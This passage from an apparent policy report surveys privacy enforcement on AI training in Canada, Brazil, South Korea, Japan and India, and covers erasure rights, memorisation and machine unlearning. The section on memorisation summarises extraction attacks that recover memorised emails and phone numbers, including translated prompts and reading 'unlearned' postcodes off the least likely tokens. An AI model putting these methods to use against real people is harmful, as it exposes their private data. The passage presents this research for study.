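The federal commissioner gave three main reasons for treating the matter as conditionally resolved. OpenAI now uses a filter that masks details such as names and phone numbers in its training data, and it has retired the two models. The public also knows more about AI than it did in 2022, so people's reasonable expectations have changed.

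The last reason is the weakest because it lets a company benefit from the publicity that its own unlawful training created, and it doesn't help someone who wrote a post in 2012 or whose neighbour wrote about her. The filter is a better reason, although the overview describes it largely as OpenAI does and gives no error rate.

The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta found that their statutes gave them less leeway than the federal regulator had, and concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data. Filtering makes training less harmful, but it doesn't provide the missing consent. The federal regulator therefore accepts OpenAI's training on conditions, but the training breaks the law in British Columbia and Alberta.

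Neither province announced an order for OpenAI to stop, though both had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images and delete the ones it had. They joined the other two regulators in monitoring OpenAI's commitments, which include a notice to users who aren't logged in and clearer data exports. The last commitment with a deadline was due in early November 2026, and OpenAI must report every quarter until it has met them all. None of the joint commitments requires OpenAI to delete the old scraped data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* mentions no fine.

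### Grok in Canada

The federal commissioner's other major AI case began with training, but the only ruling so far is on outputs. On 27 February 2025, after a complaint, the commissioner began investigating whether the social media company X was lawfully using Canadians' personal data to train AI models. In January 2026, after users made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok, the chatbot built by X's sister company xAI, the commissioner widened the case and opened another against xAI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026).

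The findings of 11 June 2026 cover only the pictures. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), both companies used people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would reject. The companies argued that users are responsible for the pictures they request, but the commissioner disagreed because the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool.

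The main recommendation was that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused but accepted the others, including a yearly independent audit. X said its measures had cut violations by about half but did not give the starting figure, and xAI could not count the harmful pictures made in its own app. The commissioner therefore left the complaint unresolved.

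The federal commissioner could do little more. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) reports that federal law gives the office no power to compel compliance or impose penalties. The article names the Privacy Act, which governs federal bodies, but the same is true of PIPEDA, the law in this case. The commissioner has to go to the Federal Court to force a company to act. The pending Bill C-36 would introduce fines.

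The commissioner does not appear to have published any finding on X's training, 21 months after opening that investigation. The picture case took less than five months. Anyone could see the pictures, and the companies did not deny that they existed. Training happens inside a company, so outsiders depend on what it discloses. In the OpenAI case, the investigators relied on extensive written submissions from the company's lawyers and interviews with its staff.

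### Brazil beyond Meta

On 25 August 2026, ANPD (2026) announced its largest recent penalty, a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for processing children's and teenagers' data without a valid legal basis. The case was not about model training. TikTok had shown videos to people without accounts and collected their data, and had let children register. The agency found five violations and ordered ByteDance to delete the unlawfully collected data and carry out a compliance plan. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal to the agency's board.

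Meta would have had to defy the 2024 training order for more than eight years, at R$50,000 a day, to owe as much as TikTok was fined. The ANPD designed the daily fine to make Meta stop and the TikTok fine to punish past conduct, but the comparison gives some idea of what a final ruling on training could cost. A deletion order would be harder to apply to a web corpus than to TikTok's data. TikTok's data is tied to accounts and devices, while a scraped photograph of a child often has no name attached.

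The Brazilian complaint about Grok also concerned outputs. On 14 January 2026 Idec, the consumer group that had complained about Meta, asked the ANPD to suspend every Grok function that processes personal data, after users had made Grok undress people, including children, in photographs. X announced the same day that it would block such edits in certain jurisdictions, according to *Cybernews* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm TozziniFreire Advogados. It is unclear what the complaint has led to.

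Queiroz reports, from the ANPD's own figures, that by October 2026 the agency had concluded eight of the 36 sanction proceedings it had opened since 2020, with the other 28 still pending. Of the 36, 21 were against organisations that hadn't replied when the agency checked whether 56 organisations had appointed a data protection officer and set up a channel for the public. The other 15 included cases about the exposure of some 500,000 patients' data and a city's publication of the names of people with HIV and other conditions.

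Staffing is part of the reason. The ANPD grew from 50 people in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, but 188 are on loan from other public bodies and 171 are temporary. Inspecting how a company trains its models requires specialists who stay for years. The agency also prefers to get organisations to correct their practices before it punishes them, so the number of sanctions understates its work. In the same exercise, 27 of the 56 organisations fully complied without a sanction. Queiroz complains that the ANPD publishes too little to show how often this approach succeeds.

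The ANPD plans to give AI more attention. Its technical note proposed 20 enforcement activities on emerging technologies, especially generative AI, with half due by mid-2027 and the rest by the end of that year (ANPD, 2025). According to TozziniFreire's bulletin, the agency adopted the target in December 2025. A handful of inspections could produce all 20 activities, because the agency counts opening a case, issuing an interim order, issuing a partial technical opinion and closing a case as separate activities.

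The same note removed data aggregators from the list of inspection priorities. Staff reasoned that open proceedings would probably give the sector enough guidance until the agency wrote specific rules. If the ANPD also limits those rules to credit protection, as it has proposed, other companies that scrape profiles could avoid both inspection and the new rules.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has punished a company for training a model, though the data did not come from the open web. In April 2021 the PIPC fined Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, 103.3 million won (about US$90,000 at the time). The company had trained a chatbot, Lee Luda, on private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to its relationship-advice apps. Scatter Lab cited a line in its privacy policy about developing new services. The PIPC held that users could not have understood from this line that their conversations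 would be used to train a chatbot.

The PIPC was gentler with the large developers. In March 2024 it published the results of an inspection of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn, the last two of which are Korean. It found that public data used for training could contain resident registration numbers and card numbers, and that some companies didn't make it clear to users that employees might read their conversations. It recommended better filtering and clearer notices, and offered to send the developers the addresses of web pages that exposed these numbers so they could exclude them.

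That offer was more useful than a fine would have been, because the PIPC already searches the web for exposed identity numbers and can help every developer at once. But the inspection did not settle whether the companies could lawfully use the rest of the data. The PIPC took up that question four months later, in the guide that accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025, and the PIPC asked how it handled personal data. On 15 February the company suspended new downloads. In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included what users typed, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had also given users no way to refuse the use of their conversations for training.

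DeepSeek added an opt-out, and the PIPC recommended that it delete the conversations it had sent abroad. Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025. The case was mainly about transfers abroad. The part about training concerned only the app's own users, so the case did not help Korean bloggers whose pages DeepSeek had scraped.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has imposed its biggest fines for data leaks. It announced in a September 2025 notice that it had fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data breach, some 1,300 times Scatter Lab's fine. OpenAI's only known Korean fine, 3.6 million won in July 2023, was for failing to promptly report a fault that had exposed the data of 687 Korean users.

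Japan's regulator, the PPC, acted early but has done little in public since. In June 2023 it warned OpenAI not to acquire sensitive data without consent. It told the company to try to keep such data out of what it collected for training, to reduce whatever got through as soon as possible, and to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. The PPC did not rule that OpenAI had broken the law. It reserved the right to take further action, but no formal order appears to have followed.

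By asking OpenAI to make an effort, the PPC in effect tolerated some unlawful collection of sensitive data as long as the company deleted the data afterwards, even though deletion doesn't undo the unlawful collection. The exemption for statistical processing that the Diet passed in July 2026 may make some of that collection legal.

### India before May 2027

India has no enforcement record on training because the relevant duties don't yet bind anyone. The Government of India's *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), the notification that set the Act's timetable, brought the definitions and the sections establishing the Data Protection Board into force in November 2025. The provisions for registering consent managers, licensed services through which people can give and withdraw consent to many companies at once, followed a year later. Most of the rest, including section 33 on penalties, takes effect in May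 2027.

Rijo (2026) gives the date as 13 May in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas gives 14 May in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*, because it counts from the day the Gazette appeared.

The Board still had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026. MeitY had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, with 30 days to apply, but a ministry official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were not final (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The ministry had meanwhile opened an online portal for consent managers, whose applications go to the Board for a decision.

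Since 13 November 2026 the Act has also allowed the Board to inquire into a consent manager's breach of its registration conditions, but the Board can't impose a fine for such a breach because section 33 isn't in force. It can't inquire into any other breach until May 2027.

Once section 33 applies, the Board will be able to fine a developer up to ₹250 crore, the Act's maximum, for security failures and up to ₹50 crore for training on an adult's data without consent. It can't fine a developer under the Act for copying pages before May 2027, but the Act will apply to any covered data the developer still stores.

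Until then, people have to rely on older law. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act lets people claim compensation from a company that carelessly handles their sensitive data. The rules under that section don't count information freely available in the public domain as sensitive, so they offer little help against scraping. The courts can hear constitutional claims, but many judges would rather leave data protection to the Board. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing body of case law that refers litigants to the Board, which has existed only on paper.

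### Twelve cases, two final rulings on training

The main cases sort by what each regulator was looking into:

| Case | Main issue | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Scatter Lab, 2021 | Training on private messages | Fined |
| Japan, OpenAI, 2023 | Training on sensitive data | Warning, no ruling |
| South Korea, six AI companies, 2024 | Training, and staff reading chats | Recommendations |
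| Brazil, Meta, 2024 | Training on public posts | Banned for minors' data, allowed for adults' data, main inspection apparently open |
| Canada, X, from February 2025 | Training on Canadians' data | No finding yet |
| Canada, OpenAI, 2026 | Training on scraped data and chats | Violations found, regulators split on whether changes suffice |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Transfers abroad, with training on chats as a side issue | Recommendations, app restored |
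| Canada, X and xAI, 2026 | Outputs | Violations found, unresolved |
| Brazil, Grok complaint, 2026 | Outputs | Unclear |
| Brazil, TikTok, 2026 | Children's data | Fined, compliance under review |
| South Korea, OpenAI, 2023 | Leak | Fined |
| South Korea, SK Telecom, 2025 | Leak | Fined |

Six of the twelve cases are mainly about training, two about outputs, two about leaks, one about children's data and one about transfers abroad. Regulators reached a final decision on training in two of the six, and only the Canadian findings on OpenAI dealt with scraped web pages.

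Lack of capacity explains some of this. India's Board can't rule on anything without members, and the ANPD has 28 other sanction proceedings to finish. But it doesn't explain the approach in South Korea and Japan, where established regulators chose to give advice.

A ruling also becomes less likely as time passes. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so neither model was in use when the Canadian commissioners published their findings. Companies usually change their practices during an investigation, and a regulator that mainly wants better practices then has less reason to rule on the old ones. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI each persuaded a regulator to let them continue by making or promising changes. This gets safeguards into use quickly, but other developers never learn whether the original training was lawful.

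Regulators may also be reluctant to issue a ruling they would then have to enforce. If scraping personal data without consent is unlawful and consent is impossible to get, nearly every chatbot on the market has the same legal defect, and a consistent regulator would have to order them all withdrawn. No regulator has given this as its reason for holding back. But British Columbia and Alberta did reach that conclusion about OpenAI, and they responded by asking for progress reports. Presumably they thought that ordering a withdrawal would do more harm than good.

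The next rulings on training may come from the ANPD's main inspection of Meta and the Canadian investigation of X. Both concern platforms that trained on posts from their own services, so even a clear decision in either case might not settle how the law applies to a developer that crawls the open web.

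## Can people withdraw consent or have data erased once a model has been trained?

People can sometimes make a developer delete their data from its files and leave it out of the next model. Removing the data from an existing model is much harder, because the only sure method is to retrain the model without it. India's Act gives a right to erasure only to people who agreed to the processing, so people whose details a crawler copied have no such right. Brazil and South Korea give such people some rights, but they can use these only if they know a developer has their data.

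### Rights in India, Brazil and South Korea

| | India | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent | At any time, but earlier processing stays lawful | At any time, but earlier processing stands until she asks for deletion | At any time |
| Stopping processing that doesn't rest on consent | No general right | Only if the controller has broken the law | She may ask for suspension, with exceptions |
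| Erasure | Only data she consented to or volunteered | Data processed on consent, and any data that is unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed | Data she has had access to, unless another law requires its collection |
| Data she made public herself | No rights, because the Act doesn't apply | Rights apply | Rights apply |

India's right to withdraw consent works for a chatbot's own users. Suppose a woman lets a company train on her conversations in June, the company trains a model in September, and she withdraws consent in December. The September training remains lawful, but under sections 6 and 8 of the Act, as published on India Code, the company must stop using her conversations within a reasonable time, make its contractors stop too, and erase the conversations unless another law requires it to keep them.

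Section 12, on erasure, covers only data for which a person "has previously given consent". The nurse can't use it to erase her phone number, which the Act doesn't cover. The Act does cover her colleague's illness, but the colleague never consented, so she can't use section 12 either. The colleague would have to complain to the developer, and then to the Data Protection Board, that the developer had no legal basis for using her data. The Board could fine the developer and issue binding directions, which might include deletion. Oddly, a developer that scrapes data unlawfully has to erase it only if the Board intervenes, even though one that asked permission would have to erase it on request.

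Brazil's law suits scraped data better because Article 18 lets a person demand the deletion of unnecessary or unlawfully processed data, whether or not she ever consented (the article is reproduced in LGPD Brazil's *Personal Data Subject's Rights in Relation to the Controller*). The nurse can argue that training doesn't need her phone number. The colleague and the patients can argue that the developer had no legal basis at all. CyberBRICS's *The Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD)* (2020) notes that the right to deletion after withdrawing consent has exceptions in Article 16. One lets a controller keep anonymised data for its own use, and a developer might argue that a trained model is anonymised data.

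In South Korea, a person can ask a developer to suspend processing, and the developer must normally do so without delay, according to Prighter's *Suspension of Processing of Personal Information*. The developer has ten days to report back on an erasure request. If it got the data from someone else, it must also disclose the source when the person asks. Under the *Personal Information Protection Act*, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, making a request must be no harder than the original collection was. That is a demanding standard for a scraper, which collected the data without the person doing anything. These rights don't cover pseudonymised data.

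### Deleting a page from the crawl and the corpus

A developer can delete a page from a raw crawl, but first it has to find the page. Searching for a phone number is easy. To find a remark about someone's illness, the developer needs the person's name, workplace and probably the diagnosis, so the person has to hand over more data to get the old data removed. The developer must also keep a record of the request, or its next crawl will collect the page again. It can store a scrambled version of a phone number to recognize it later, but a scrambled version of a sentence won't match a paraphrase.

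The developer also needs to delete the data from the filtered corpus, including any reposts of the page and any copies in older versions. If the developer does this before training, the data never reaches the model. After training, deletion affects only later models. It can also make the existing model harder to check, because without that data the developer can't easily tell whether the model's answer about someone came from the training data or was made up.

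### Memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. It mostly learns patterns, such as what an email address looks like. But if a particular address appears often enough, the model can learn to reproduce it, an effect researchers call memorisation.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured how much personal data seven openly available models, with 70 million to 6 billion weights, reproduced from their training data. That data included emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. Because those emails are public, the researchers could check each address a model produced against them. They ran 5,000 prompts at a time, some with a blank email header and others with the opening words of a real message, and collected 315,000 responses.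 These contained 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers, about 2% of the addresses and 4% of the numbers in the emails.

The models were far more likely to reproduce addresses that were repeated in the data. They reproduced only 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. Among models that differed only in size, one with 1.4 billion weights produced about 40 times as many real addresses per run as one with 160 million. Today's leading models are far larger, but their developers also filter more and train them to refuse such requests, so these rates don't carry over directly.

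A model probably won't have memorised the nurse's phone number if she mentioned it in one post. But if she put it in the footer of her blog, a crawler may have copied it hundreds of times, and removing duplicate pages wouldn't remove those copies because each page is different.

Newer models memorise personal data from ordinary web pages too. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave models the 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle in Common Crawl. The 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 correctly completed 329 of 4,695 email addresses and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers.

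When the researchers gave the same model French translations of the passages, it still produced 195 of the addresses and 111 of the numbers, although a check of 600 translated passages found no exact copies online. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could therefore miss many leaks. Rewording the passages in English reduced the leaks more than translating them did. Leaks of handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number.

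This experiment is better evidence that a model stores a phone number than that strangers will find it, because someone who has the passage usually has the number too. Phone numbers are also stronger evidence of storage than email addresses, which a model can sometimes guess from a person's name and a company's domain.

### Retraining, unlearning and output filters

Filtering out the personal data and retraining is the most straightforward remedy, but according to *LACUNA* (2026), a test for unlearning methods, it is infeasible because training costs so much. Developers can instead try machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the existing model. Many methods train the model to maximise a sum like this:

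error on the data to forget + λ × performance on a sample of other data

The first term makes the model worse at producing, say, a phone number. The second, weighted by λ, discourages it from getting worse at everything else. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested 19 unlearning methods on a Llama model they had trained on Enron emails and news articles. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 14.5% of direct questions about people's contact details. After either of two common methods, it answered fewer than 0.5% correctly. When the researchers trained the unlearned models a little further on 50 examples, the share of correct answers rose to between 54% and 58%.

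The original model reached 61% after similar fine-tuning, and a model that had never seen the emails reached 13%, presumably because many work addresses follow a pattern. So most of the supposedly forgotten data was still in the model. One method, which alters the model's internal layers, kept the figure to about 20% but cut the model's score on questions about the news from 27 to 8.

An unlearning method can hide a fact in a way that makes it easy to recover. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, trained models to memorise their details and then applied five unlearning methods. After one of these methods, a model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but it ranked the correct letters and digits as the least likely. The researchers recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters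 by choosing the least likely character at each step. The same technique recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the data.

That postcode test covered only five of the invented people, and the trick requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Users of a hosted chatbot don't normally have that access, but anyone who downloads an open model does. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents an unlearning method that resists this kind of relearning better than older methods, though not as well as retraining.

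The cheapest option is an output filter, which checks the model's answers and blocks, for instance, private phone numbers or anything about a person who has objected. A developer can add one within days, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not protect people when someone runs the model outside the developer's service. It is also much better at recognising a phone number than at deciding whether a remark about an ill nurse refers to the nurse who objected.

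### Does a model contain personal data?

If a trained model contains no personal data, the duty to erase covers only the training corpus, and a developer can keep or sell the weights even after people have asked it to delete their data. Hamburg's data protection authority took this position in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words, not text about anyone. The Enron experiment lends this some support. In a typical run, one model produced 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 matched an address in the emails. The model was therefore an unreliable source of real addresses, and some of the matches could be lucky guesses.

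But the models reproduced the most repeated addresses at about 160 times the rate of those that appeared once, which luck doesn't explain. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, treats successful extraction as proof that the model has memorised the data internally. Weights can contain data even though they are only numbers, as a digital photograph does. India's Act defines data as a representation of information suitable for "processing by human beings or by automated means", which seems to include weights from which a program can produce a person's phone number.

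Whether a trained model contains someone's personal data is best judged person by person. A model may well contain the address of a manager whose signature appears in thousands of training emails, but not the address of someone mentioned in only one. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board similarly advised regulators to assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. The technology unit of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, thinks that sharing a model tends to involve the data "mathematically present" in it. This is right about the manager but probably overstated for most other people.

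In India, withdrawing consent doesn't make past training unlawful, but the developer must stop processing the data, which includes storing it. If the weights contain the data, keeping the model breaks India's Act unless the developer can remove the data or has another legal ground for keeping it. South Korea's Act requires a controller that destroys data to prevent its "recovery and revival", and most of the unlearned models in Chen and colleagues' test would not meet that standard.

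Developers could also argue that Brazil's right to deletion doesn't cover a model's weights. The LGPD defines deletion as removing data from a database, meaning a structured set of personal data, and weights don't look much like one. But Article 18 also lets people demand blocking, which DataGuidance's translation defines as a temporary suspension of processing. An output filter could plausibly count as partial blocking.

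### What regulators accept

Regulators have mostly settled for changes to future training. Brazil's ANPD let Meta resume training on adults' posts with an opt-out that applied to new processing. Canada's commissioners obtained no commitment from OpenAI to delete its old scraped data. South Korea's guidelines, which recommend cleaning data before training and filtering outputs, also discuss unlearning, according to BABL AI, an AI auditing firm.

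This is a reasonable compromise for hosted chatbots. Retraining a huge model for each request would be wasteful, and developers replace their models often. OpenAI retired GPT-4 about two years after releasing it. If a developer deletes someone's data from its training corpus, the data should disappear from its service within a few years, unless the developer trains the next model on the old one's answers.

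The compromise works badly for open models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also depends heavily on trust in developers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten data can remain in a model even when the standard tests don't detect it, so a developer could honestly but mistakenly assure a regulator that it had erased someone's data.

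According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD's 2024 study notes that developers keep refining their models, which makes it hard to say when processing ends or what should happen when someone revokes consent. The study doesn't resolve either question.

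## Do these laws change what developers collect, filter and disclose?

Data protection laws have changed whose chats and posts some companies train on, but their effect on what developers scrape from the open web is much harder to find. As defenders of these laws expect, developers have to some degree filtered out personal data, left out minors' data, offered opt-outs, and replaced some scraped pages with licensed or synthetic data. They might have done so anyway because of copyright suits, European law, bad publicity or the wish for a better model. Stronger evidence of the laws' effect would be a change that closely follows a law or a regulator's decision, or one that appears only in the countries covered.

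### Users' chats and posts

Microsoft says in its privacy FAQ for the Copilot chatbot that it trains on people's conversations unless they opt out, except in Brazil, China (excluding Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam, where it uses no user data for training. It says it may expand training to more countries, but only gradually, to ensure that it complies with local privacy laws. The FAQ covers the version of the app that Microsoft began replacing in August 2026.

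Microsoft's decision to leave some countries out of training on Copilot conversations is good evidence that these laws affect what data developers use, because the company itself cites privacy law and loses useful training data by leaving a country out. Microsoft explained in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it wanted the conversations partly to teach its models colloquial phrases and local references.

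The list fits the record of enforcement better than the wording of the laws. It includes Brazil and South Korea, which both accept legitimate interests as a legal basis, but not India, whose Act is stricter. Brazil's ANPD had ordered Meta to stop training and South Korea's PIPC had fined Scatter Lab, while India's consent rules don't take effect until May 2027. After that, consent will require "a clear affirmative action", so a company that wants to train on Indian users' chats should have to ask them first. If Indian users still have to opt out in late 2027, the Act will have changed little.

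Exclusions of this kind can be temporary. According to Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI*, the 2024 list also included Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every EU member state. All have since been removed. Canada's removal is awkward because Quebec's regulator found in May 2026 that OpenAI should have left users' chats out of training by default.

Microsoft-owned LinkedIn followed a similar course. In 2024, when it was already training on American members' data, it promised to leave out the EU, Switzerland and the UK "until further notice". Tar (2025) reported in *LinkedIn to expand AI training to EU and UK* that it reversed this a year later, using legitimate interests as its legal basis and offering an opt-out. LinkedIn had spent nearly a year in discussions with regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU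 and UK Users’ Data* (2025). The Irish regulator, the DPC (2025), identified several risks in the plan and made recommendations.

LinkedIn began training on those members' profiles and public posts on 3 November 2025, along with data from Canada and Hong Kong. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) responded with *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users’ Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025), which reminded users to check the changes. Regulators had won a delay, and presumably some safeguards, but LinkedIn still uses members' data by default.

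Other developers change their documents from country to country more than they change their defaults. OpenAI's general policy, published as its *Korea privacy policy*, allows it to train on what users type unless they opt out. It refers readers in Europe and South Korea to separate texts, but not readers in India or Brazil. OpenAI also has a consent form for Korean users. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* adds sections for Canada, Brazil and South Korea, and ThePrint (2026) reports that the company kept them in its mid-2026 update. These sections cover matters such as local rights, transfers abroad and, for South Korea, a representative in Seoul.

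| | India | Brazil | South Korea | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (older Copilot app) | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training on user data | No training on user data | Trains on chats unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI | General policy | General policy | General policy, Korean addendum and consent form | Separate policy |
| Anthropic | General policy | General policy and a section on Brazilian rights | General policy and a section naming a local representative | General policy, which lists European legal bases |

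An opt-out may also change less than it appears to if few people use it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training.

### Scraped pages

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that what it collects from the web differs by country. OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may train on public blogs and forum posts, which would include the nurse's page. It leaves out sites that aggregate personal information, filters the rest to reduce personal data, removes duplicates, and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Anthropic says its crawler stays out of password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt files. Both companies make people's rights depend on where they live. OpenAI, for example,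 lets people object "in certain jurisdictions".

These laws may affect what developers do even when their practices are the same across countries. A web page rarely shows where everyone it mentions lives, so a crawler can't easily apply Brazilian rules to Brazilians and Indian rules to Indians. A developer worried about one country's law may find it simplest to apply the same filter to all its data, and a comparison between countries would then miss the effect.

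The timing of OpenAI's filters fits several explanations. The Canadian commissioners found that OpenAI did little filtering for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By December 2024, the company said that it tried to remove sites that mainly aggregate personal information (Axios, *What OpenAI knows about you*, 2024). In September 2025, an OpenAI executive told a conference of privacy regulators that the company planned to publish the "privacy filter" it uses in training (The Asia Business Daily, *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*). OpenAI has since released the filter (MLex, *OpenAI releases filter to help developers screen out personal information*).

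All of this happened after the Canadian investigation opened in May 2023, and the federal commissioner later gave the filter as a reason for treating the case as conditionally resolved. The investigation may well have hastened these changes. But Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT two months before the Canadian case began, and the GDPR is the only privacy law that OpenAI names when it explains its legal basis for training. Its choice of audience for the announcement suggests that it had regulators in mind, but doesn't show which ones.

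**Minors.** Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training in every country, and Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use its services. OpenAI accepts users from 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. These rules apply company-wide, so they can't be responses to one country's law alone. Tao and colleagues found that xAI once treated everyone under 18 as a child but later lowered the limit to 13. India's Act requires a parent's consent up to 18.

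The age rules apply to account holders. None of the three companies' notices describes a filter for children who appear in scraped pages.

**Licensed and synthetic data.** The Canadian investigation found that almost all the pre-training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from scraping. OpenAI now lists third-party partners as one of its three main sources and increasingly uses synthetic data, which its own models generate. It uses synthetic data mainly to fill gaps where real data is sparse, and says that this data "may also support" privacy. OpenAI gives no proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much scraped text either source has replaced.

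### Changes in privacy policies

The most direct test of timing comes from Tao and colleagues, who collected 74 successive versions of nine developers' privacy policies, mostly from the Wayback Machine, up to August 2025. They used software to match each sentence with its closest counterpart in the next version, and found 3,463 edits. They then sorted the edits by topic and compared their timing with 18 events, including product launches and regulators' actions.

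Policies usually changed at the same time as a launch. When Mistral, a French developer, released its product in December 2023, it replaced a statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with a description of the data it collects. Other changes came after regulators acted. OpenAI explained its legal bases and added notices on model training a month after Italy's ban. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok.

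The researchers call these correlations. Their timeline also gives more weight to Europe, because they looked for legal cases in a database of GDPR decisions. They found Brazilian and Canadian sections in Anthropic's policy and separate Brazilian terms from Meta, but didn't link these to a particular decision. The regulatory effects they could date were European, and each affected only the company concerned.

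The policies didn't become much clearer as they changed. The median reading level rose from 14.8 years of American schooling in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025. The share of sentences containing a hedging word, such as "might", fell only from 81% to 75%. Some promises also got weaker. Mistral changed its claim to use "best practices" to filter personal data to "good practices", and in May 2025 it deleted a promise to make commercially reasonable efforts to de-identify user data before training.

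South Korea's PIPC scores privacy policies, and its results give some support to the view that local law matters. In an assessment published in March 2026, foreign providers of generative AI did worse than Korean ones on all three measures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026):

| Measure | Foreign providers | Korean providers |
|---|---|---|
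| Appropriateness | 28.3 | 44.6 |
| Readability | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Accessibility | 9.0 | 13.4 |

Some services did not give a legal basis for their processing, and some explained people's rights only in English. Language may explain part of the gap between Korean and foreign firms, since Korean companies already write for Koreans. The PIPC plans to send recommendations to companies that need to improve and to score them again in 2027. Higher scores for the foreign firms would be fairly good evidence that Korean law affects disclosure, because few other pressures would make a company improve only its Korean notices.

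### Crawler blocks and other causes

The largest measured change in what developers can collect came from website owners. *terms.txt* (2026) describes an earlier audit of large training corpora, which found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023. By April 2024 they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used web corpus.

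Site owners seem to aim their robots.txt rules at AI in particular. In a sample from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), robots.txt files named OpenAI's GPTBot more often than any other training crawler, at 19.9%, compared with 14.7% for Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The paper cites a test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed the rules. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025) studied the sites behind CommonPool, the image dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, and found that these sites barred AI crawlers from all their content far more often than they barred Google's image crawler.

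Data protection law probably had little to do with this rise, which came soon after the release of ChatGPT. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as serving as a licensing system, which fits publishers who want payment better than people who want privacy. As with Singapore's digital barriers, the choice also belongs to the site owner rather than the people the site mentions.

A website's opt-out sometimes comes from its platform's default settings, without the owner having decided anything. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) examines how far opt-outs reflect owners' choices or these defaults. Opt-outs can also come too late. The study of CommonPool, a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive, found that many sites in it now block Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that the owners objected only after the crawler had copied their pages.

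The purpose of some filters is clear. Microsoft excludes paywalled pages and sites on the US government's list of notorious markets for piracy, which is plainly about copyright. Excluding sites that aggregate personal information, or masking names and phone numbers, makes sense mainly for privacy. The motive for removing duplicates is less clear. It makes memorisation less likely, but it also improves a model and saves computing time, so developers did it before regulators took an interest.

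Of the rival explanations, European law is the hardest to separate from the others, because developers tend to write one global notice with the GDPR in mind. *Who sets the consent signal* shows how the GDPR can shape a dataset. The researchers reasoned that an individual's domain name can be personal data, so they kept only domain names and name servers from a public Slovak registry, and released their data in pseudonymised form without other people's texts. Defenders of data protection law hope developers will do the same, but this was a small research project, and the researchers could decide in advance exactly what they needed.

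### Did the order against Meta make companies more secretive?

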